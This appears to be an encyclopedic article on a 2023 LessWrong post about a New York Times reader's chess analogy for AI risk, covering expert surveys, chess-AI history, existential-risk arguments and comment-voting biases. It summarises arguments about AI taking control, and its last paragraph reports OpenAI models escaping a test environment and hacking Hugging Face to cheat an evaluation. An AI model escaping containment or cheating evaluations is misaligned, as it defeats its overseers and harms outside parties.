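# "An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers" (LessWrong, 2023)

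## The post, its author and the column behind it

*An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers* is a post that Julian Bradshaw published at 23:09 UTC on 12 March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI where many people who work on AI risk write. AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The post takes about a minute to read and consists mostly of a comment that a New York Times reader, under the name "Dwarf Planet", left beneath a column on AI by Ezra Klein. In this "chess comment", a parent describes being overtaken at chess by a teenage daughter and warns that AI will overtake humanity in much the same way. Times readers can click to recommend comments they approve of, and this one had the most recommendations under the column when Bradshaw looked.

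A later archive listing shows the post with 211 points and 14 comments. Points come from LessWrong members' votes, and long-established members' votes count for more, so the score is not a count of voters. The post tied with one other for twelfth place among posts from March 2023, when the top post had 630 points.

Klein's column cites Katja Grace, who runs well-known surveys of AI researchers, and a survey by AI Impacts, the research organisation she co-founded. A LessWrong commenter pointed this out under Bradshaw's post, adding that Klein seemed "pretty plugged into this scene." Grace did not write that post, but three days earlier she had published one of her own on LessWrong, about how bad machine learning researchers expect the future to be.

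### Klein's column

Klein became known as a political blogger in the mid-2000s and then wrote for The American Prospect and The Washington Post. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him later in 2023, he co-founded the news site Vox in 2014 and moved in 2020 to the Times, where he writes a column and hosts a podcast, The Ezra Klein Show. He was thus a general political journalist with a large audience, whose readers would not come to him specifically for AI risk.

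The column, "This Changes Everything", ran in the Sunday edition. Klein argued in part that nobody understands the new AI systems. He wrote that their builders can describe them in general terms, as programs that predict the next word in a sentence, but that anyone who looks closer finds billions of arithmetic operations and no explanation a person could follow. He also asked why people who think a calamity so possible keep building the technology, and considered several answers. Citing the AI Impacts survey, he reported that AI experts gave a median probability of 10 percent that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that extinction or something similar would follow. He found this hard to fathom and asked readers whether they would work on a technology with such odds. The LessWrong writer Akash excerpted this passage in *The Overton Window widens*, a collection of press coverage of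 AI risk from 23 March 2023.

Bradshaw called the column "surprisingly sympathetic" and noted with evident pleasure that it linked to LessWrong and quoted Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback. A week later, in the audio commentary *My View on A.I*, Klein (2023) said society might be in "a potentially brief interregnum" before change becomes faster than is safe.

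Klein sympathized with the worry but was not confident that it would work as a political message. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he doubted that a call to pause AI because it might kill everybody could win. He preferred to require that companies meet some standard before releasing a system, such as being able to explain its decisions. He thought regulation was very unlikely to come out of a LessWrong post, though he had seen good ideas from such posts end up in policy papers.

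### Katja Grace and the AI Impacts surveys

Grace leads research at AI Impacts. In the TIME profile *Katja Grace*, she told Pillay (2024) that she does not enjoy running the survey but thinks people would be more wrong about researchers' opinions without it. She said that someone who listened only to the five loudest AI researchers on Twitter would get quite a different picture.

The round Klein used is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Between June and August 2022, the organisation wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts defined "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked respondents to assume that such machines will exist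 one day and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

"Extremely bad" is vague, so AI Impacts also asked random subsets of respondents one of two more precise questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. The other asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems causes the same result, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that it could come from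 the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a more specific story more likely because it fits one's picture of how things go. If the second explanation is right, naming a mechanism made the danger seem more likely even to specialists, and the story about a chess-playing daughter may affect readers in a similar way.

Klein quoted the median answer to the control question, which was higher than the 5% median for the other question. His number was accurate, but it came from 162 answers, and he described it as the chance of "wiping out humanity", which left out disempowerment.

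The next round, in October 2023, was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers from six publication venues took part. The table compares the two rounds.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
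| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, median | 5% (149 answers) | 5% (1,321 answers) |
| The same from human inability to control AI, median | 10% (162 answers) | 10% (661 answers) |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |

Klein's 10% therefore held up in a sample four times the size. But the gap between the two medians overstates the difference in opinion. In 2023, 51% of those who got the control question answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of those who got the more general one. Because people tend to answer in round numbers and about half of each group answered 10% or more, a few respondents are enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

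Wording mattered much more elsewhere in the survey. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. They also warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. They review other surveys, including one from 2022 in which the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, and 3% among AI experts.

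Critics have asked whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace answered them in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. By her account, AI Impacts did not mention the topic in the invitation and paid respondents, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey reached its last page. The response rate that year was 15%, compared with 4% for a similar recent survey. These facts make a large bias less likely but cannot rule one out, because 85% of the people contacted did not take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite possibility, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It adds that experts have no track record on this kind of prediction.

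*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, shows how much self-selection can affect survey results. Before the event, people who had chosen to attend answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The study attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with the altered wording and two years of AI progress between the surveys. People who write and rate comments under a newspaper column on AI are also self-selected.

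Grace ran a fourth round of the survey in 2024, after rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. At the end of October 2025 she said its results were "coming soon".

### Recommendations and Bradshaw's three claims

Times readers can comment on many of the paper's articles and recommend other readers' comments they like. The site shows how many recommendations each comment has received, and readers can sort comments by that total. The total doesn't show why people recommended a comment. They may have found the reasoning sound, enjoyed the story, or shared a general unease about technology. Totals also change as more readers arrive, so a ranking is accurate only for the moment it was recorded.

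Bradshaw's first claim in the post is that the chess comment was the most recommended one under the column "as of Sunday 11pm UTC", nine minutes before the post went up. A LessWrong reader who later copied out the totals found that the same comment still had the most recommendations.

Bradshaw's second, broader claim is that Times comments on AI risk are generally "either dismissive, or just laden with general anxiety about tech." The only support is the second- and third-placed comments under the same column, one of which Bradshaw classed as deeply dismissive and the other as generic anxiety. The post gives no count and no sample of comments from other articles, so the claim is the impression of someone who reads such threads. It still matters, because the chess comment's place at the top would be unremarkable if sympathetic comments often did well at the Times.

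A poll from the same season suggests that the wider public, at least, was not dismissive of AI risk. Akash's *The Overton Window widens* cites a Monmouth University survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That worry is compatible with either half of Bradshaw's description, but it makes it less surprising that readers liked a comment on the subject.

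Bradshaw's third claim, drawn from these two observations, is that there is "hopefully something to learn" from Dwarf Planet about messaging. Bradshaw did not specify the lesson, which could lie in the parent's voice, the chess, the absence of technical terms or the warning at the end. The title makes a stronger claim than the body. It states that an argument resonates with the newspaper's readers, while the body reports one comment's rank on one evening and expresses a hope.

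### March 2023, and the post's later standing

The post appeared shortly before AI risk became a regular news topic. OpenAI released GPT-4 two days later, on Tuesday 14 March. According to the programme notes for *Freaked Out?*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show from the following week, the new model scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the 10th. The notes also list an essay by Grace, "Let's Think About Slowing Down A.I.", among the works mentioned in the episode. At the end of the month, the non-profit Future of Life Institute drew wide coverage with an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. *Widening Overton Window* (2023), a LessWrong discussion thread opened in response, records that several members of Congress had spoken about the risks of AI and that a Fox News reporter had raised them at a White House press conference.

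Both threads on the subject borrow the term "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming strange. In those weeks, LessWrong members were asking whether the window now included AI risk, and how to talk to people who still found the subject strange. That helps explain why such a short post drew the votes it did. The readers who had put the chess comment in first place by that Sunday had not yet seen GPT-4 or the open letter.

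LessWrong's own institutions recorded no lasting interest in the post. Each year the forum's members vote on which posts from an earlier year have kept their value. Under the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024), a post needed two positive votes to enter the discussion phase and at least one written review to reach the final vote. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) reports that members nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and that 209 received both a review and a positive total. Fifty earned a place in the site's "Best of LessWrong" for the year.

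Bradshaw's post is not in the ranked results. It may have been nominated, since the results do not list nominated posts that were eliminated earlier. Several posts from the same month with fewer points did make the ranking, including one on a fallacy about salt in pasta water, which had 170. LessWrong automatically generates the notice beneath Bradshaw's post about a possible place in the top fifty, so the notice is not evidence that anyone had selected the post.

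## The chess comment and its argument, step by step

Dwarf Planet opens the chess comment with a dig at the people in Klein's column, wondering how many AI researchers have children. The comment then tells a story, which *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers* reproduces in full. The parent, a reasonably good player, taught a daughter chess when she was very young and for years held back so that she would win often enough to gain confidence. When she was thirteen, the parent found within weeks that holding back was no longer necessary. The two were level, and then, "gradually and then very suddenly", the daughter leapt past.

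The parent could still roughly follow her play, such as when a knight or rook moved to gain an advantage, but had "no clue how to defend against these attacks". Positions that looked like wins turned out to be ambushes. The parent had grown used to having the upper hand and now lost every game.

In a short final paragraph on AI, Dwarf Planet writes that parents want their children to surpass them, but the "summoners" of AI are creating entities "whose motives are not human". Dwarf Planet argues that humanity is about where the parent was before the daughter caught up, "confident and complacent", and that very soon it will start to lose every game and "our turn in the sun will be over."

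The word "summoners" comes from Klein's *This Changes Everything* (2023). Klein borrowed his colleague Ross Douthat's idea that building AI is an act of summoning, and added that the coders casting the spells have no idea what will come through the portal. He also wrote that people are deeply biased towards expecting tomorrow to be like today, and that the hardest thing to appreciate about AI is how fast it improves. The chess comment illustrates both points with an example from home life.

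As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. One side wins for years and comes to expect it.
2. The other side keeps improving, and within weeks the contest goes from easy wins to parity and then to defeat.
3. The losing side can see the winner's moves but cannot counter them.
4. The losing side also misjudges its own position and takes traps for opportunities.
5. Past wins gave no warning of any of this and bred complacency.
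6. A child's success is welcome to a parent, but AI's motives are not human.
7. Humanity is now where the parent was, so it will soon lose every game.

The comment up to the point about complacency describes one family's experience, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. The conclusion also depends on claims about AI's motives and humanity's present position, for which the comment gives no separate evidence. The parent lost even though both players could see the whole board. If that carries over to AI, watching what a system does offers little protection to people who can't tell the purpose of its actions.

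### Why steady improvement can feel sudden

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points each player will score, with a draw counting as half a point. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose the parent's rating stays at 1500 while the daughter's rises 200 points every six months. These numbers are invented, because Dwarf Planet gives none.

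| Time | Daughter's rating | D | Daughter's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1300 | −200 | 0.24 |
| 6 months | 1500 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 1700 | 200 | 0.76 |
| 18 months | 1900 | 400 | 0.91 |
| 2 years | 2100 | 600 | 0.97 |

The daughter's rating rises by the same amount each year, but her results improve much more in the first year, when she goes from about a quarter of the points to about three quarters. In the second year her score rises by only 21 percentage points, because only about a quarter of the points were left to gain.

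The curve is equally flat at the other end. A daughter 600 rating points behind would score 0.03, and one 400 points behind would score 0.09. Over ten games the difference is about half a point, which a parent could easily miss, even though she would have improved as much as she later does in going from equal to clearly stronger. A long run of wins therefore shows who is stronger now but very little about how fast the other side is catching up, and this point is the most solid part of the chess comment.

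The formula does not fully explain the "span of weeks". At the rate in the table, eight weeks of progress adds about 60 points, which raises the daughter's expected score only from 0.50 to 0.59. She may have improved faster than that, but the parent's habit of holding back probably matters more. While the parent was deciding how often she won, the results did not show her strength, so a gap that had been closing for years became visible only at the end.

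### How chess programs overtook people

Machines did overtake people at chess, so the comment's picture can be checked against the historical record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), written primarily by Grace, puts the human range between a rating of about 800, for a beginner, and 2882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. A program played at beginner level by 1957. The program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006, so crossing the human range took about 49 years.

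Both dates are debatable. The one for beginner level comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his sources. Many people would put the later date at 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. AI Impacts replies that winning one match does not prove a higher rating, but its own *Historic trends in chess AI* treats 1997 as the moment when chess programs became superhuman. If the later date is 1997, the crossing took 40 years, which is still far longer than a few weeks.

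Chess programs also improved without a great leap. AI Impacts looked at the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found that it rose in a nearly straight line. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress. It coincided with a stronger version of Rybka, but also with the association's move to faster computers.

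The slow history and the parent's experience are compatible. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish list began in 1984 with a program rated 1631. Ratings rose about 58 points a year from there to Rybka's 2902 in 2006. At that pace, a program goes from 200 points below a given player to 200 points above in about seven years, so any one player went from winning comfortably to losing badly in that time, even though programs took half a century to cross the whole human range.

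The parent is one player, but humanity includes players at many levels. Chess programs beat beginners first, then club players, and champions last, so the champions had decades of warning that the parent did not have. Whether people will get similar warning about AI in general depends on whether it also passes them one level at a time.

A single program can learn much faster than the field advances. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with only the rules of chess. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and how the game will probably end, and a search uses those estimates to choose moves for both sides. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the result and to the moves the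 search chose, and the improved network plays more games. AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was rated about 2300 at thirteen, the age of Dwarf Planet's daughter. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) summarises an interview in which he recalled watching the network learn over a day. He could "still just about compete with it" at lunchtime, but by tea time it was better than all grandmasters, and by dinner it was better than the world champion.

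AlphaZero's case is much closer to the chess comment than the 49-year history is. But programs had already been stronger than the best humans for eleven years, so AlphaZero did not surprise anyone by overtaking human players. Its learning speed also depended on 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, and on rules that make it immediately clear who has won. Few things people care about can be practised millions of times in an afternoon with a clear result each time.

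In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace noted that programs took about four decades to cross the human range in chess and about two in backgammon. She argued that if individual abilities cross the human range slowly and at different times, an AI that combines them should not cross it much faster. One reason she gave for doubting this was that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while a very rough calculation gave about 300 points for a doubling of human brain size. AI that scaled as brains seem to could cross the human range more quickly. A reader of her post added that the human range in chess may be wide mainly because some people train much more than others, in which case it is weak evidence about the range of general intelligence.

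The history does support the chess comment's account of what happens after programs reach the human level. They kept improving, and by July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record. The Elo formula predicts that a human rated that far below the program would score about two points in 100 games. The figure is rough because the Swedish association rates programs by their games against one another, but "lose every game" is a fair description.

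### What the argument leaves unstated

Four premises connect defeat at chess with the end of humanity's turn in the sun, and Dwarf Planet states none of them.

One assumption is that skill at chess carries over to the world. The programs that beat the champions are poor evidence for this. Hassabis points out that Deep Blue could not even play tic-tac-toe, and he attributes its intelligence to the grandmasters and programmers who built it. Chess is also unusual because both sides start with equal armies, so skill decides nearly everything. Outside the game, one side can have more money and authority, as a parent does over a child who beats them at chess.

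The argument also depends on human and AI aims conflicting, and motives can be "not human" without being hostile to humans. A LessWrong reader of a later AI Impacts post argued that today's models have a sophisticated grasp of human motives, because they learn from human writing and companies then turn them into assistants. That grasp would make an AI less likely to misunderstand what people want, but the AI could still want something else. In the chess game, the daughter presumably won partly because she understood what her parent was trying to do.

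The argument also requires the contest to be zero-sum, so that one side can gain only what the other loses. Chess is zero-sum, since the two players' expected scores always add up to 1. Much of life is not zero-sum, and even chess players have gained from stronger machines. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his "hero", and AI Impacts suggests that the human rating record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them.

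Finally, the argument requires that people be unable to decline to play, though the parent could stop playing chess. Klein's column offers some support for this requirement. He describes races between companies and between the United States and China, in which anyone who slows down expects the others to speed up. But he also names a collective, enforceable decision to slow AI down as one of two possible ways forward, so he did not think people had to keep playing.

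### The same worry in written-out arguments

Grace and Nathan Young compiled AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which presents similar worries as numbered premises with counterarguments. Grace later tested the arguments on the public. Three of the ten are closest to the chess comment.

The chess comment is closest to the argument from competent non-aligned agents. According to this argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be competent enough to gain the power they need, so they will control the future and steer it against human interests. The chess comment includes the competence and the outcome, and its line about motives takes the place of the claim that people will fail to make AI's goals compatible with human welfare. It assumes that AI will have goals,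 which is natural in a story about chess, where the opponent is always trying to win. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals, and that there are many forms of power, so an advantage in competence may not defeat all the others. It adds that the argument seems to apply equally to corporations, which have not ended human control.

The second species argument leaves out the question of goals. It holds that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so something that does both better than humans will dominate humans. Like the chess comment, it relies on a gap in ability to predict what happens to the weaker side. Two good counterexamples are that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them, and that powerful countries do not generally wipe out weaker ones. Human dominance may also owe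 more to accumulated culture than to individual brains.

The argument called "loss of control via inferiority" shares only its starting point with the chess comment, that AI is better than people. It doesn't require AI to be an opponent. In this argument, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions over to it, and they end up with no control of the future. AI Impacts answers that people already own software far superior to them at many tasks without losing power to it, and that AI systems would have to compete for users' trust.

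None of these involves suddenness, which gives the parent's story much of its force. The list covers it separately under "loss of control via speed", the argument that events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. The counterargument is that AI may speed up human participation too.

Writing out each argument this way lets a critic see exactly which steps to challenge. The chess comment is harder to dispute but also supports less, because a reader has to supply most of the premises.

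### LessWrong readers' objections

One LessWrong reader, who thought the comment well constructed, expected some people to object that AI may not reach human level outside constrained tasks such as chess. That was a serious objection in March 2023, but it was much weaker by late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single general model that scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The same model leads in science, office work and operating a computer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found it ahead of its rivals overall, though another general model, Claude Fable 5.1, was stronger at software.

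These abilities are broad but uneven. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) gave models difficult professional tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12%, but they built the test to be hard for the strongest models, so the low score does not show that people would do better. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best model's programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs, which were not written under a one-hour limit.

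General models are not good at chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said that specialised programs such as Stockfish would beat all of them "without a doubt". Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later reported a significant improvement from one generation of its Gemini models to the next, but in July 2026 the blogger jonathan still put language models "barely at the novice level" in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. Chess was a poor guide to how AI would overtake people, because the programs that easily beat people at chess can do little else, and the models that do research mathematics would probably lose a chess game to Dwarf Planet's daughter. The comment was right to expect that AI would overtake people in much more than chess, though "every game" remains an exaggeration.

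Another reader denied that the argument was valid: "is his time over because his daughter is better at chess"? This reader saw the daughter's victory as a beginning. Dwarf Planet's comment partly answers this, since it grants that parents want their children to surpass them and applies the line about the sun only to AI. But the objection exposes a weakness, because in the one case the comment describes, defeat hurt only the loser's pride. The danger comes entirely from the difference between a daughter's motives and an AI's, and the chess game provides no evidence about that difference.

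A third reader replied that the comment was less an argument than an "emotionally compelling anecdote" that conveys a realisation, by which the reader meant the whole final paragraph. On this reading, it is a mistake to test the story for validity, because it lets people feel what it is like to be overtaken while still confident, which a list of premises does not do.

That defence works for the story but not for the paragraph the reader picked out. Another commenter pointed out that the paragraph seems to contain several arguments, or at least to rest on assumptions that not everyone accepts. The admirer conceded that Dwarf Planet was "definitely making some specific claims." These include that AI's motives are not human and that defeat will come "very soon". The researchers in the 2022 survey thought high-level machine intelligence would not have an even chance of arriving until 2060. AI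 has since advanced quickly enough to make "very soon" look more reasonable, but a parent's memory of losing at chess is not evidence for the date.

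## What the recommendation counts show and how LessWrong readers took them

The LessWrong reader who defended the chess comment as an anecdote was unsure whether it was popular mainly because of its arguments or its emotional pull. The only evidence available was the recommendation counts, which a different commenter under *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers* copied out some time after Bradshaw posted. The chess comment then had 910 recommendations. The next five had 877, 790, 682, 529 and 390, and no other comment had more than 350.

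All six totals are very high for the Times. Muddiman and Stroud (2016) studied comments readers sent to the Times between October 2007 and August 2013 in *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments*, published by the Center for Media Engagement. The median comment had two recommendations in the months they compared before and after a 2011 redesign, and the average in August 2012 was about 11. The Times has gained many subscribers since then, so these figures are only a rough comparison.

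### The runners-up

The writer of the second-placed comment, a single sentence as the LessWrong reader copied it, complains that no technology has been potentially more transformative and "less desired or asked for by the public." The third commenter finds it arrogant of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to call AI probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on, and names projects the commenter considers more important, such as ending poverty and keeping the planet from burning. The fourth, who had lived and worked in the Bay Area, answers Klein's question of why people who think a calamity possible would build the technology at all. The commenter says they do it for money, and that capitalism, not AI, will destroy humanity.

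The chess comment led the second by 33 recommendations, or less than 4%. The next three comments drew 2,349 recommendations between them, more than two and a half times the chess comment's total, though one reader can recommend several comments. All three express resentment of the AI industry or its product, and none describes AI taking control from humans. The counts alone are equally good evidence that complaints against technology companies resonate with Times readers.

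Bradshaw described the second comment as dismissive and the third as generic anxiety. Those labels don't quite fit the later list, where the second comment grants that AI may be transformative and the third mocks the idea that it is important. They fit well if the ranking was still changing when Bradshaw recorded it and the two comments later swapped places.

The commenter who copied out the totals also replied to the three runners-up. The second reminded them of Grace's essay on slowing AI down, but they thought many people do want new AI tools. They objected to the third because advanced AI could help with climate change, poverty and genetic disorders. They answered the fourth by saying that plenty of people would still want to work on advanced AI for less pay. These replies are reasonable, but they don't address what the votes might show about the audience, which was the subject of Bradshaw's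 post.

### Why first place is weak evidence

Times readers can recommend a comment but cannot vote against it, so a comment that divides readers can still top a list ranked by recommendations. Readers who found the chess comment silly could ignore it or reply, but neither would lower its total. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard lets readers vote both ways. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) examined 1.2 million comments there. The average comment had 5.4 votes for it and 1.4 against, so about one vote in five was negative.

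Readers who vote on comments are also self-selected. Böwing and Gildersleve cite figures showing that women make up 45% of Der Standard's online readers but only 20% of its active commenters. The Times also does some of the selecting. Rajadesingan's *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (2026) found that only 24% of nearly 80,000 sampled Times articles from 2013 to 2020 had a comment section. The Times also screens comments before publishing them. Any statement about "NYT comments", including Bradshaw's, therefore applies only to the comments the paper approved on articles it opened to comment.

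Early comments also have an advantage. Most users never change the order in which a site displays comments, and on some platforms they see only 3% of them. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental health forums on Reddit, simulates voters who arrive at a steady rate and pick at random among the comments already posted. Early comments do well in the simulation only because they are there longer, but the real votes favoured them even more strongly. Bradshaw did not record when Dwarf Planet posted, so the post doesn't show how much of the chess comment's lead came from timing.

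Early votes can also influence later ones. This effect is hard to separate from quality using ordinary scores, because a comment with a high score may simply be good. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor addressed this problem with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an artificial positive rating, an artificial negative rating, or no artificial rating.

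According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see a comment with an artificial favourable rating was 32% more likely to rate it favourably. Such comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. Unfavourable ratings had no comparable lasting effect because other users voted those comments back up. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers also checked whether the early rating had merely attracted voters more inclined to approve. They found little sign of this and concluded that some users had changed their opinion.

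A 25% effect is much larger than the chess comment's lead of under 4%. If only the chess comment had received such a boost, it would otherwise have had about 728 recommendations and come third. This is only an illustration, since its rivals may have had the same luck and the Times has no negative votes. The effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for IT or economics, and a column on AI could belong in either group. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher who was not involved in the study, asked whether the lean towards approval was peculiar to the site studied. Early luck could plausibly have decided the order of the top few comments, but it is a poorer explanation for why the chess comment was among them, hundreds of votes ahead of nearly all the others.

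Some evidence suggests that this was unusual. Juarez Miro compared 563 comments that Times staff had picked as the best with 400 picked by readers, and the two groups agreed only 17.2% of the time. According to Juarez Miro's *The comment gap* (2022), readers reward comments that are confrontational, direct and in line with their own side, while journalists prefer conciliatory and articulate ones. Muddiman and Stroud found that a comment mentioning the political right drew 3.4 more recommendations than one that did not, and 7.0 more if it also contained an insulting word. The three runners-up suit readers' taste for confrontation, but the chess comment did well with little confrontation beyond its opening dig at AI researchers.

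### Advice on messaging

One commenter said that surveys, focus groups and message testing could replace guesses about what resonates with Times readers. Message testing means showing different messages to samples of people and measuring how their answers change. The commenter disclosed that their company sells these services, but the advice is still sound, because a tester can choose who takes part, decide at random who reads which message, and ask people afterwards what they believe. Another commenter asked whether the company had any results to share, and nobody in the thread supplied any, though researchers have since run experiments of this kind on AI risk messages. Votes do have one advantage over surveys, because Times readers had to find the chess comment worth finishing among many others, while survey respondents read whatever the researcher gives them.

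Other readers were more willing to draw a lesson from the ranking. One had tried to explain the danger to friends in the social sciences but had never found a good way to convey how serious it was. The chess comment's manner, "human-centered rather than logically abstract", seemed to this commenter the best way to reach non-technical people. That may be right, but the second-placed comment is evidence against it, since it is one sentence of complaint with no characters or story and came within 33 votes of winning. Nobody had tested whether the story made the difference by showing similar readers the same warning in abstract form. Another commenter thought the story did a great job but was much more impressed by the twelve-page introduction to AI safety in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

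Another suggestion was that the chess comment works because it only describes a scenario, without offering a plan or telling readers how to feel, and that perhaps people need small pieces more than the complete argument. The claim about feelings is doubtful, since a parent who writes that "our turn in the sun will be over" is unlikely to leave readers cheerful. The lack of a plan may well have helped, because a reader who wants to ban advanced AI and one who wants more safety research can both recommend the comment without noticing that they disagree. But that makes the vote less useful to anyone hoping to build support for a particular policy. The other leading comments, at least as copied, don't offer a plan either, so the lack of one can't explain why the chess comment beat them.

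A fourth commenter questioned whether to start with such specific messages. The commenter thought the public had not yet absorbed the idea that AI is a serious risk, or even that it would transform people's lives fairly soon, so general wariness might have to come first. People who met the detailed case too early would reject it and perhaps become more firmly opposed. By this reasoning, the vaguely anxious comments that Bradshaw seemed to consider poor were fairly good news, and certainly better than dismissal. The commenter offered this as a guess about how opinion develops, and a single evening's votes are not enough to test it.

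One commenter sensed an undertone of worry about mass unemployment in the chess comment and suspected that a sizeable share of those who recommended it, though "hopefully not a majority", had confused that worry with AI risk. The chess comment never mentions work, but its description of a capable adult suddenly outclassed by a newcomer could easily remind readers of losing a job to a machine. The recommendation count doesn't show how many readers took it that way. The commenter expected the confusion to cause serious problems later. One likely problem is that people who fear for their jobs may want help for displaced workers, which would do nothing to keep AI under human control.

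### Times comments in 2026

These guesses can be compared with a later analysis of Times comments. In 2026 the LessWrong user gabrielrecc had Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, sort the comments on a guest essay by Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about artificial superintelligence. In *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a Times article reprinted by The Star, a journalist who met Soares that May describes him as baffled that more reporters weren't covering the threat.

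The analysis included all 199 comments with at least two upvotes, which had 4,372 upvotes in total. Claude put each comment under one of 29 themes. The table gives a selection.

| Theme | Comments | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Money and greed will keep the race going | 8 | 547 |
| Soares is right: slow or pause AI and coordinate internationally | 12 | 456 |
| AI learned its bad behaviour from humans | 7 | 358 |
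| Government has failed | 7 | 323 |
| AI is a project of tech oligarchs and end-stage capitalism | 14 | 284 |
| Serious existential alarm | 11 | 246 |
| AI is not an agent and does not want anything | 16 | 200 |
| The alarm is itself marketing or hype | 8 | 152 |

Anger about money ranked first under this essay, up from fourth under Klein's column. The two themes about greed and capitalism drew 831 upvotes, 19% of the total. Existential alarm ranked only eighth, but the second-ranked theme consists of people who agreed with Soares and wanted action, and those two themes together drew 702 upvotes, or 16%. These readers apparently saw no conflict between blaming greedy companies and fearing what the companies build. None of the 29 themes concerns unemployment, so job loss does not seem to have driven the votes here, though it may have in 2023.

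Outright dismissal did poorly, with the last two themes in the table accounting for 12% of the comments and 8% of the upvotes. This is very different from the threads Bradshaw remembered, but raw totals from the two years are not comparable. The top six comments under Klein's column had 4,178 recommendations, nearly as many as all 199 comments under Soares's essay combined.

A month earlier, gabrielrecc had done the same with comments on the Times's coverage of an incident that July. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that two of OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Existential alarm was the most upvoted theme in the comments, although the Times article was not mainly about existential risk. To gabrielrecc, both results suggested that existential risk was by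 then well within the Overton window, at least for the paper's left-leaning readers. The commenter who wanted general wariness first might have predicted roughly these results, though a real break-in may have done more to change minds than three years of gradual persuasion.

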